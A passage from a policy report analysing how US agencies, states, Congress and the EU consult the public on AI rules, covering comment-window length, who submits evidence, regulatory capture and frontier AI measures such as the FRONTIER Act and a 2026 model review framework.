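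| Published in the last three months of a presidential election year | 3.3 days shorter | 4.6 days shorter |

Much of this is to be expected from officials who want useful comments, since longer rules take longer to read. The effect of ideology is smaller, but Potter sees it as a sign of strategy. An agency at odds with Congress risks having its rule blocked. A longer window gives the agency time to gather supporters, whom members of Congress would then have to oppose to stop the rule. If anything, this runs against the Administrative Conference members' fear of short windows for contested proposals.

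However, a long window doesn't always mean that an agency sincerely wants comments. Agencies at odds with Congress also scheduled about 10 percentage points more of their comment days during congressional recesses, when members are less likely to act on a complaint.

The SEC episode fits Potter's account loosely. Gensler's shortest comment periods came while his own party controlled both houses of Congress, so he had less to fear from Congress. SEC officials told the auditors that they mainly considered a rule's complexity and any statutory deadline when setting comment periods. But in the auditors' survey, 58 percent of staff named direction from the chair's office as a key factor, and complexity came second. The survey also covered years before Gensler, so its results do not reflect only his tenure.

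Potter's result also has an innocent explanation. An agency facing a hostile Congress may expect tougher arguments about its rule and want better information. Bell's commentary on Potter's later book (both titled *Bending the Rules*) discusses how hard it is to separate sincere motives from strategic ones. Bell finds Potter's evidence ambiguous on why agencies write long or unreadable notices, but accepts that agencies sometimes use procedure strategically.

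*Feasibility and Feedback*, a conference paper from April 2026, develops a formal model in which an agency chooses both the content of its proposal and the length of the comment window, and tests the predictions on real proposals and comments. If agencies do make these choices together, proposals with short and long windows differ before anyone has commented. For example, an agency might give its ambitious proposals long windows and its cautious ones short windows. The ambitious proposals might then change more simply because the agency had more to give up, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to the longer window.

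The bias can favor either long or short windows, depending on the outcome measured. Long and difficult rules get longer windows, probably attract more comments and may take longer to finish, so comparisons will tend to overstate both the delay and the additional comments that a long window causes. Statutory deadlines shorten windows and also weaken economic analysis, so comparisons will tend to overstate how much a short window harms quality. Even the steep drop in comments in the farm worker case is weak evidence about length alone, because the Labor Department had also ruled out comments on the merits.

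### How to isolate the effect

No causal estimate exists of how a longer window affects speed, participation or quality. The cleanest way to get one would be to assign windows at random. An agency that issues many proposals would finish the text of each before drawing its window, for example 45 or 90 days, so that officials could not adapt the text to the window. The agency would also have to apply the same policy on late comments to every proposal, because leniency toward late comments in the 45-day group would give that group extra time.

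If agencies set comment windows by lottery, researchers could compare how long the rules took to finish and how much they changed, as judged by readers who didn't know which window each rule had. To measure participation, they should count distinct arguments and the kinds of people who made them, since a longer window might only bring in more copies of the same letter. The study would need many rules, probably several hundred, because a difference of a few weeks is easy to miss when some rules take months and others take years. Section 553 would probably permit the lottery, though someone who disliked a resulting rule might call its randomly chosen deadline arbitrary.

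A cheaper study could use delays at the Federal Register. If the SEC gives two proposals comment windows of 45 days from official publication, and one waits four weeks for publication while the other waits two, people get two extra weeks to work on the first. About 63 percent of the SEC's proposals from 2018 through 2022 drew comments before official publication, so people do use this time. If the wait depends mainly on the publisher's backlog, comparing proposals with long and short waits would be close to comparing proposals given more or less time at random. Researchers would have to account for document length, because longer proposals may take more time to publish and also attract more comments.

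Changes in the law could help too, but the effect of the most recent one would be hard to isolate. In February 2025 President Trump brought the SEC and other historically independent agencies under Executive Order 12866, which recommends a comment period of at least 60 days. The order already applied to other agencies, so in principle researchers could compare the two groups before and after the change. But the SEC also got a new chair that year and expected to lose the equivalent of 447 full-time staff, either of which could affect its rules. A House bill from May 2024 would have required at least 60 days for every SEC rule and might have made a better test, but Congress did not pass it.

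## Who comments on AI policy and what evidence they bring

How much a public body learns from a comment period depends on who comments and what they submit. The most detailed study of comments on US AI policy is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, which Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington released in November 2026. They counted the sources that commenters cited and compared companies with other commenters.

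### How the study counted evidence

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for AI terms and chose 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Many were requests for information, in which an agency asks questions without proposing a rule, so the findings describe comments on AI policy in general more than comments on draft rules.

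The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggests that such comments rarely contain much substance. At least 8,327 of these short comments came from individuals. The researchers also dropped campaign letters, supplementary attachments and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments, about a fifth of the total. Their statistical model includes only 26 of the 40 dockets, so the other 14 apparently had no comments left after filtering.

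To find citations, the researchers marked about a hundred comments by hand, then had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, search the whole set for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. On the hand-marked comments, the model found about 90 percent of the sentences that cited a source, and 82 percent of the sentences it returned were correct. The researchers classified 26,540 citations, of which 54 percent were to websites, 20 percent to research articles, 19 percent to government documents and 6 percent to legal sources.

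A source counted only if the commenter marked it with something like a link or a footnote. A company that described its own test results without linking to anything supplied no evidence by this measure, and neither did an illustrator who described losing work to image generators.

### What each group supplied

A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. The table gives each other group's citations as a multiple of the business figure, for comments of the same length. An asterisk means the difference from businesses could easily be due to chance.

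| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society organizations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, universities, government bodies and civil society cite significantly more research and more legal sources than businesses. The claim about research holds for all three, although the figure for government bodies could be anywhere from about 2 to 14. The difference in legal sources is clear only for civil society and trade associations.

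Trade associations complicate the comparison because many of them represent the same businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which companies rely on informal sources and their associations make the legal arguments. An agency that reads both sets of comments may get a fairly well-documented account of what industry wants.

The study compares comments of equal length, which matters because in its model a comment twice as long contains about 2.4 times as many citations. A business comment twice as long as a university comment would therefore match it in total citations. Comparing comments of equal length shows well who documents their claims most thoroughly, but it shows less well who sends the most material, which is what an overworked official would notice.

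The researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so unusually often, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them produced 55 percent of all self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organizations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

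Of the research articles that universities cited, 40 percent were their own, the highest share of any group, compared with 16 percent for businesses. Preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) made up 64 percent of the research that businesses cited from themselves, compared with 38 percent for universities. Across all research citations, 42 percent were to preprints, and this share did not differ reliably between groups. That level of reliance on preprints is probably normal for a field that moves as fast as AI.

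The paper's title comes from a distinction between "honest brokers", who widen officials' choices, and "issue advocates", who narrow them. The paper calls civil society groups honest brokers because they cited every kind of source more often than businesses did. That label seems too generous, because a group can cite research, statutes and news articles that all support one position. The researchers acknowledge that their data do not record which policies a comment endorsed. They also did not measure whether officials used any of the evidence.

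### Three consultations compared

*Lost in Translation*, by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, also records who took part in the Australian, US and Colombian consultations and what the governments did afterwards. It counts short comments too, so individuals are much more visible.

| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Openly available models | National AI roadmap |
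| Days open | 64 | 36 | 8 |
| Responses | 510, of which 447 published | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Companies | 106 | 30 | 18 |
| Universities and research groups | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Nonprofits | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| Business associations | 30 | 9 | Counted with companies |
| Government bodies | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Colombia's form asked people more about their sector and personal background than about whom they represented, so its count of one "individual" is not comparable with the 241 in the United States.

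Australia had the smallest population of the three but received the most responses. Its longer consultation window may explain this. The government's virtual town hall and 11 roundtables could also have encouraged more people to write, as could a royal commission's report, released during the consultation, on Robodebt, a scandal over automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits. Colombia's ministry, by contrast, released its draft two days before the window opened and did not attach it to the call for comments. One respondent reported having trouble finding it.

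The material itself could also discourage people. The US request contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few.

Australia gave the fullest reply. Five months after the consultation closed, it published an interim response that summarized the comments, answered some named submissions and announced a temporary expert group to design safeguards. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration mentioned in its final report that it had sought comments but did not show how they had affected the text. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the comment deadline. The ministry told Moreno that staff had analyzed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant contributions, but the final text kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes.

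Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh for Australia, since they link the expert group to requests in the submissions. The evidence shows that the other two governments did not explain what they had done with the comments, which is a failure but doesn't prove that nobody read them.

### Do AI companies dominate through information?

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how an industry can capture its regulator without bribes or job offers. US administrative law does not limit how much information people can send to an agency, and they have incentives to send too much. Well-funded participants can therefore submit more technical material than officials or smaller groups can absorb.

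*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes a book that, as early as 1978, advised regulated companies to hide a damaging document in "a mountain of irrelevant material". Companies could also supply some facts and withhold others.

Regulators' reliance on companies' expertise is one reason to worry about regulatory capture in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds two more reasons, rapid innovation and the concentration of resources in a few firms. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) call capture by AI companies and governments an emergency. They identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* explains that they worked from news articles about large AI events. News coverage can show which methods companies use, but it is a poor guide to how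 often those methods succeed.

In comments of a given length, businesses cited less than most other organizations. This does not fit well with the simplest form of the argument, that companies overwhelm agencies with evidence. Expert interviews point the same way. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* None of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts raised information overload in only one interview, giving the example of the many industry comments on a federal framework for managing AI risks. Most did not think that US AI policy had been captured, though many were concerned about the level of industry influence.

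However, the experts described other ways of using information. In 15 interviews they mentioned agenda-setting, such as persuading officials that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. In nine they mentioned information management, which often means withholding facts. For example, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than their critics.

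A company may have an information advantage even if its comment contains few citations. The most useful evidence about a frontier model may be in internal test results that the company has never published and so cannot cite. Tran and colleagues' data cannot distinguish a company that has little to add from one that is withholding evidence. Their study is good evidence that businesses do not cite more sources than other commenters, but it leaves open whether AI companies have an information advantage outside public comments.

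### Influence before a draft is published

Much of that advantage may operate in private. Experts in 13 of Wei and colleagues' interviews named direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, as an important channel. According to a count the paper cites, industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. A docket would contain only companies' public positions, and the paper notes that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

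*Rulemaking in the Shade* examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry averaged 84 contacts with the agency before each proposal, while public interest groups averaged 0.7. The stage before a proposal was published lasted a little under four years on average, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. No study has measured such contacts for AI rules.

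The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a think tank that favors less regulation, argues that this contact was necessary. CEI's *Sen. Warren’s Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking* explains that EPA had to base its standards on the best-performing plants, so it had to learn how those plants worked. CEI puts the average at 170 industry contacts per rule, though accounts of the study differ on this number. The argument is reasonable, and an AI regulator would also need information from companies. But an agency with that need can still hear too little from anyone else while it decides what to propose.

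Some groups get similar early access in AI policy. Colombia's government consulted academics and industry leaders before releasing its draft roadmap, and US officials briefed a few firms on the unpublished federal framework. Access to drafting has also been an issue for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models.

### Who can answer a long draft in two weeks

Early contact with the agency probably makes a short comment window more unequal. In the EPA study, companies had almost four years to make their case before publication. Cutting a 60-day window to 14 days would remove a small part of their total time, but most of the time available to people who first saw the rule at publication. None of these studies tests how a shorter window affects different groups, so this argument is inference.

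The best clues come from how groups prepare comments when they have more time. Holm and Goodwin examined 88,925 comments on five federal climate and energy measures. Large companies and national environmental groups had the staff to cover many technical issues. Smaller organizations tended to focus on one issue and often signed joint letters. Most individuals sent form letters, nearly all based on fewer than ten templates.

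If AI commenters work the same way, a large developer could probably answer a 200-page draft on model testing in two weeks. It employs lawyers and engineers, already has the test results, and may have discussed the main ideas with officials. A national advocacy group with AI specialists could probably do so too. Trade associations are harder to predict, because they have experienced staff but may need their members to agree on a position.

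A small nonprofit would struggle to read the draft, find an expert and circulate a joint letter during a short comment period. A university researcher might send a quick opinion but could rarely run a new experiment. People who don't follow the Federal Register might not hear about the draft until the comment period had closed. AI tools may help small groups with the reading, but they can't supply missing test data or get other organizations to sign a letter.

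If universities dropped out, agencies would lose the group that cites the most research. By Tran and colleagues' figures, one university comment has about as many research citations as eight business comments, each of the same length.

Colombia offers some evidence against this prediction. Academics submitted most of the responses there, so a very short window does not always keep them out. However, they were answering an online form about a policy roadmap, which is easier than analyzing a binding technical rule, and some may have known about the roadmap from the earlier consultation. A better test would compare who responded to US dockets on similar AI subjects with different deadlines. Tran and colleagues' collection could be a starting point if they restored the short comments they removed.

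## Consultation on frontier AI rules in the United States

The main federal measures on frontier AI have had very different amounts of consultation, and the binding ones did not last. The table lists them from most consultation to least.

| Measure | Public draft | Comment window | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on misuse of powerful models, 2024–25 | Two drafts | 45 days, then 59 | Second draft expanded; compliance voluntary |
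| Reporting by frontier developers, 2024 | Yes | 30 days | Never made final |
| Export controls on AI chips and models, 2025 | No | 120 days, after issue | Abandoned before most duties began |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | None | Six companies signed; text public |
| Framework for government review of models, August 2026 | No | None | Reportedly final; text not public |

### Guidelines and technical standards

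The measure with the most consultation was a set of voluntary guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, for example to develop weapons. The AI Safety Institute, a federal office since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a draft in July 2024 and took comments until September 9. It also invited comments on a second draft in January 2025, which added material on biological and cyber risks and on openly available models.

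Some private standards bodies also have consultation rules. INCITS, which writes American standards for information technology, follows procedures set by the American National Standards Institute. To issue a standard on frontier risk management as an American National Standard, it would have to hold a public review of 30 to 60 days, depending on how people can get the text. The committee would have to try to resolve objections, tell each objector in writing what it decided and why, and offer an appeal. It would also have to hold another public review if it made a substantive change to the draft.

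These duties are in some ways stricter than section 553, which doesn't entitle a commenter to a personal reply. They don't guarantee broad participation, since following a standards committee takes time and expertise that large companies are more likely to have. But a small developer or a university researcher can at least read the draft and object to a particular sentence.

### The 2024 reporting proposal

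On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report every quarter on their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Operators of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The bureau asked for comments on the reporting schedule, the thresholds and how it should store sensitive information.

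The comment period closed on October 11, after 30 days. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which sets its own 30-day minimum for comment and lets an agency waive the comment requirement in urgent circumstances. The proposal was fairly short and covered few companies, so 30 days was probably enough for the developers. The deadline was tighter for outsiders who wanted to question whether a statute about industrial production for national defense could support a permanent reporting system for AI.

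President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the proposal on January 20, 2025, 101 days after the comment period closed. The bureau never issued a final rule, so there is no final text to check for the effect of comments.

The comment period did little to limit what the government knew about frontier models. Commerce had surveyed developers under the same statute earlier in 2024, and it could collect information while it consulted on a permanent rule.

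### The 2025 export rule

The bureau took the opposite approach with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an interim final rule published on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration. The rule extended license requirements for advanced AI chips to most of the world and controlled exports of the weights (learned numerical parameters) of the most powerful closed models. Eighteen allies and partners got broad exemptions, while most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import.

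The public could comment until May 15, a long window by federal standards. But the rule had taken effect before it appeared in the Federal Register, and companies had to comply with most of it from the day comments closed. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret. Governments in the middle group, including Poland's, objected to how it treated them.

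One argument for issuing export controls without warning is that buyers will otherwise stockpile the goods. This was a real concern for chips, but secrecy before publication could prevent stockpiling only if the restrictions then applied quickly. The rule gave buyers in newly restricted countries about four months between publication and the main compliance date, which was longer than a 60-day comment period would have given them.

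On May 13, two days before the deadline for comments and compliance, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with countries placed in the second tier, which were also the critics' main objections. However, the comments may have had little to do with the decision, because it came from an administration with different views on AI regulation.

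The reporting proposal and the export rule both failed after the same election, although only the reporting proposal had a prior comment period. Skipping that step let the Biden administration finish the export rule before leaving office, but the rule still did not last. Companies and foreign governments spent four months preparing for restrictions that mostly never applied.

### The 2026 review framework

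The next federal attempt avoided rulemaking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing such models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using its section on the review system to create mandatory licensing.

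Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had requested this. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and says officials reportedly finalized the review framework in early August without publishing it.

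About two months passed between the executive order and the finished framework. An ordinary 60-day comment period would have taken up nearly all of that time and delayed the framework substantially. The administration could have published a draft with a shorter comment period, or published the final text and invited comments afterwards. Instead, firms learned of the contents through private briefings.

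There are reasonable arguments for consulting privately. A model that can find serious software flaws may be dangerous within days of release, and reviewers can learn about the model faster if the developer trusts them with unpublished results. A detailed public list of what triggers government concern might help attackers and let developers tune a model to pass the tests. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so officials can consult all of them in one meeting. A voluntary process is also easier to change when a test stops being useful.

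These arguments justify keeping some test results and methods secret, but not the whole framework. People would not need to learn how to attack a power grid to comment on how long a review may take, which partners may get early access, and how a developer can dispute a decision. The companies consulted also have no particular reason to speak for their smaller competitors or for people whom a model might harm.

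The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that the government showed what could happen to a developer that released a model without approval and then asked the next developer to hold back. It also warns that, without published rules, an administration could favor a company it liked or demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. The article does not show that officials have done either.

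The main question is whether a developer can refuse. OpenAI's decision does not settle this, because a company may have its own reasons to cooperate, such as sharing the government's concern or wanting federal contracts. But the export controls came only two weeks before OpenAI's restricted launch, and a sensible executive would have taken them into account. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

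If the framework binds developers in practice, someone could argue in court that it is really a rule and needed notice and comment. Such a case would be difficult to bring because the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the challenge would have to target the departments that carry out the order. Outsiders also do not have the text, and the companies that have it need the government's goodwill for their next release.

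### The White House accord

The September 29 accord was more open because the public could read the companies' promises. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing" by the industry.

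The Cato Institute welcomed the accord as a flexible alternative to licensing. Companies can choose their own auditors, who look for weaknesses in company controls before those weaknesses cause harm. Cato also expects the commitments to have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks a public commitment. This reasoning supports voluntary commitments but weighs against keeping them confidential, which would make them much harder to enforce this way.

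Cato's reservations are mostly about matters that a comment process might have raised. The accord requires "robust" internal controls but does not specify who decides whether they are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from government action, or whether the penalty for failure could be a ban through export controls. Smaller companies were not included in the negotiations, yet courts might one day treat the accord as the standard of care for the whole industry. A new developer could then be bound by terms that its largest competitors negotiated.

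The accord has already led to more specific demands. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31, 93 days after the signing, to hire external safety auditors. Much of the accord's usefulness depends on the choice of auditor, and a fixed date could push several companies toward the same few firms. Auditors, who did not sign the accord, would be well placed to point out practical problems like this.

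Some critics want the government to set the standards itself. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition did not ask for a public comment period in the letter, but it may not have needed to, because section 553 would normally require one if Congress told an agency to write such standards as regulations.

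### What the states require

State frontier AI laws set most duties in the statute itself, so the main chance to influence them came while legislators were considering the bills. Later consultation concerns the details, which each state handles differently.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under it. The state's administrative procedure act requires at least 60 days for comment on an ordinary proposal and 45 more if the agency substantially revises it. To finish a rule by January 1, the office would have had to publish a proposal by about the start of November 2026, or earlier to leave time to consider the comments. There was no sign of a proposal by early December.

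Developers will have duties under the statute even without a rule, though they may be unsure how the office will interpret those duties. The office could fill the gap with an emergency rule, but it would have to explain why it could not have started earlier, since the legislature settled the final version of the Act in March. An ordinary proposal in early 2027 would leave developers uncertain for a few months but allow them to comment on the details.

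California's frontier law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department invited anyone to submit views through an online form and said it would review only input submitted that way before June 1, 2026.

The form asked for views on each definition, not on a draft recommendation, which makes it closer to the early input stage of a rulemaking than to a comment period on a proposal. The law gives people some idea of what to address, because it requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether outsiders can verify this, and how simple the test is. The department must also consider federal and international thresholds. Unlike the group behind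 the 2025 California report, the department reserved the right to publish every response with the sender's name.

The closing date left the department seven months to write its report, and some of the best evidence on the threshold appeared in that time. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations. The department may still use that disclosure, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence as well as public input. But people who filled in the form in May could not respond to it, and next year's review may be their first chance to do so. The legislature would then have to change the definition, which would give them another chance to comment.

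California has also sought advice from a much smaller group, through an expert review that Governor Newsom ordered in September. He released the recommendations in November. The experts proposed that the state set baseline safety standards, order shutdowns in an emergency and have the power to limit AI systems that design their own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Named advisers included the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield and the former White House science official Alondra Nelson.

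Two months was quick for proposals of this importance, but they are not yet rules. Powers this strong would need legislation, and an agency writing detailed standards under them would normally have to allow 45 days for comment. Newsom also told agencies to fast-track two new laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors. Agencies can draft faster in response, but such an instruction does not by itself shorten the 45-day comment period.

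*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, argues that California's early choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. These choices include how detailed a developer's safety framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Under the law, companies design and publish their own frameworks, and the state checks their claims. The public can therefore read the standard a company applies to its models, but the company doesn't have to ask for comments before adopting or changing it.

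**Illinois.** The state's law adds annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam notes. This leaves more than a year to work out what an adequate audit involves. If an Illinois agency writes audit rules, the state's administrative procedure act generally requires 45 days for public comment, followed by up to 45 days of review by a committee of legislators. An agency that started in the first half of 2027 would have time for both before 2028.

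### The FRONTIER Act's 180 days

Congress is considering much faster rulemaking. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to write three sets of regulations, covering the minimum content of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of independent verification organizations, and the kinds of change to a model or framework that trigger new disclosures.

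The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to "issue" or "prescribe" these regulations, so the deadline applies to final rules rather than proposals. The text also requires every regulation under the Act to follow section 553. This requirement matters because the Commerce Department can make export controls without notice and comment.

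A 60-day comment window would leave the agency 120 of the 180 days to draft the rules, get them through White House review, read the comments, answer the important ones and write the final text. Under Executive Order 12866, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal and another 90 to review the final rule, so two full reviews would use all 180 days.

The table shows three possible calendars. The days for drafting and replies are illustrative, while the 90-day reviews are the ordinary maximum.

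| Step | 60-day window, quick reviews | 30-day window, quick reviews | 60-day window, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the proposal | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| White House review | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Comment window | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Consider comments, write final rule | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| White House review | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Total days | 180 | 180 | 320 |

The first calendar is possible but leaves almost no room for delay. Halving the comment window saves 30 days, while cutting one full White House review to 20 days saves 70. The president can also shorten or waive the reviews, because an executive order requires them, whereas a statute requires the chance to comment. If the government wanted to meet the deadline without weakening consultation, shortening the reviews would be the obvious way to do it.

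The Labor Department's second farm worker rule is a precedent for this speed, but in that case an experienced department was restoring an old system. The Under Secretary would be writing three new sets of rules on a subject with little regulatory history.

The office would also have to be set up first. The Secretary of Commerce can appoint the Under Secretary without waiting for Senate confirmation, but hiring staff and finding premises would take up part of the same 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does little to set up the body that must carry it out.

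An office that ran short of time might skip notice and comment by issuing interim final rules and claiming good cause. With three sets of rules to write and few staff, it could cite *Petry v. Block* in support. Congress would then have made notice and comment easier to avoid in the subsection right after the one that requires it.

Missing the deadline might do less damage. An agency usually keeps its power to issue a rule after a statutory deadline, although someone can sue to make it act sooner. The July text gives large developers a year from enactment to publish their frameworks, about six months after the rules are due. If the rules came two months late, developers would still have around four months to prepare. A much longer delay would be harder to manage, because developers would be writing frameworks without knowing the minimum requirements.

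The three rules should probably be open for comment at the same time, since the licensing rule will make little sense to someone who doesn't know what the verifiers are supposed to check. This would avoid the problem in *Centro Legal*, where related proposals appeared after the comment period had closed. But people would have to read three long documents in the same 60 days.

Public comment on the licensing rule may not cover the details that matter most for a release. A license applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether the plan was adequate. The rulemaking section provides for comment on the general licensing requirements but not on individual plans. Much of the standard for judging a model could therefore come from private applications.

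### Updating the rules later

The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the framework rules at least once a year. The office can decide that no change is necessary, but any amendment would normally need another comment period. If an amendment took 401 days, the median for the major rules discussed earlier, the next annual review would begin before the office had finished the amendment.

Changes to the 10^26 threshold would be slower still. The July text lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, and an increase could not take effect until at least 180 days after the final rule. Even if comments from a company or researcher persuaded the office that a model below the threshold was dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold. California's call for input was more useful in this respect, because the state's Department of Technology can recommend a change in either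 direction.

### Consultation on the bills themselves

In June, before introducing their legislation, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act and asked experts and the public for feedback, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The draft would have blocked state frontier rules for three years. The July bill limited the block to new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and strengthened the audit requirements.

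In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that favors mandatory audits, credited the improvement to "substantial engagement and feedback." This account comes from a participant who liked the result, but the evidence of influence is still stronger than for the reporting proposal or the export rule, because there are two versions of the text a few weeks apart, with no change of administration between them.

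On November 19 Trahan released a summary of another version, which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not appeared. Democrats had won control of the next Congress since the July version, so the change may owe more to the election than to anyone's comments. It would also reduce the harm from a rushed and weak federal standard, because states could make up for its gaps, whereas the July version would have stopped them from adding new duties in the same areas.

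A summary is useful for debating policy but can hide drafting mistakes. The July text, for example, refers to a threshold in "subsection (l)" of its definitions, but the definitions are in numbered paragraphs and there is no subsection (l). The intended meaning is clear enough, but someone who read only the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the original bill would not notice the error.

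The SAFE AI Act has followed a similar path. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and invited further feedback while they worked on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft was out by December 4. Legislators who ask for comments this way do not have to keep a docket or respond to anyone, but unlike an agency writing rules under a law, they can change the law's basic design.

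### Deadlines and licensing in the other bills

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem because AI is developing so quickly. The delay would help consultation, however, because two full White House reviews and a 60-day comment window would take 240 days, leaving about 300 days to draft the rules and reply to comments.

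At the other extreme, the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to issue rules requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A 60-day comment window would leave 30 days to write the proposal, review it, answer the comments and finish the rule. The department would almost certainly have to shorten the window, skip it or miss the deadline. A shorter window might be workable because the requirement is narrower than anything in the FRONTIER Act, but someone would still have to define what counts as a shutdown for a model running in many data centers.

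Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Unless Congress provides otherwise, section 553 would apply to the general regulations that a federal agency writes under either this bill or the SAFE AI Act. The agency would not have to invite public comments on each company's release, however, because US law generally treats a license as an individual order, not a rule.

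The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, also separates writing rules from reviewing individual models. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, while the National Security Agency would review each covered model for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release a model, though MeriTalk notes that they could go ahead if the government failed to finish in time. It would be hard to fit public comment on every model into that schedule, and much of the evidence would be secret, so the rulemaking would be the public's main opportunity to argue about how the government should make these decisions.

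## Consultation on general-purpose AI rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as models helping people develop biological weapons. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The Act states them in general terms, so much of the detail comes from a voluntary Code of Practice and from guidelines and implementing rules issued by the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

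### Three drafts of the Code of Practice

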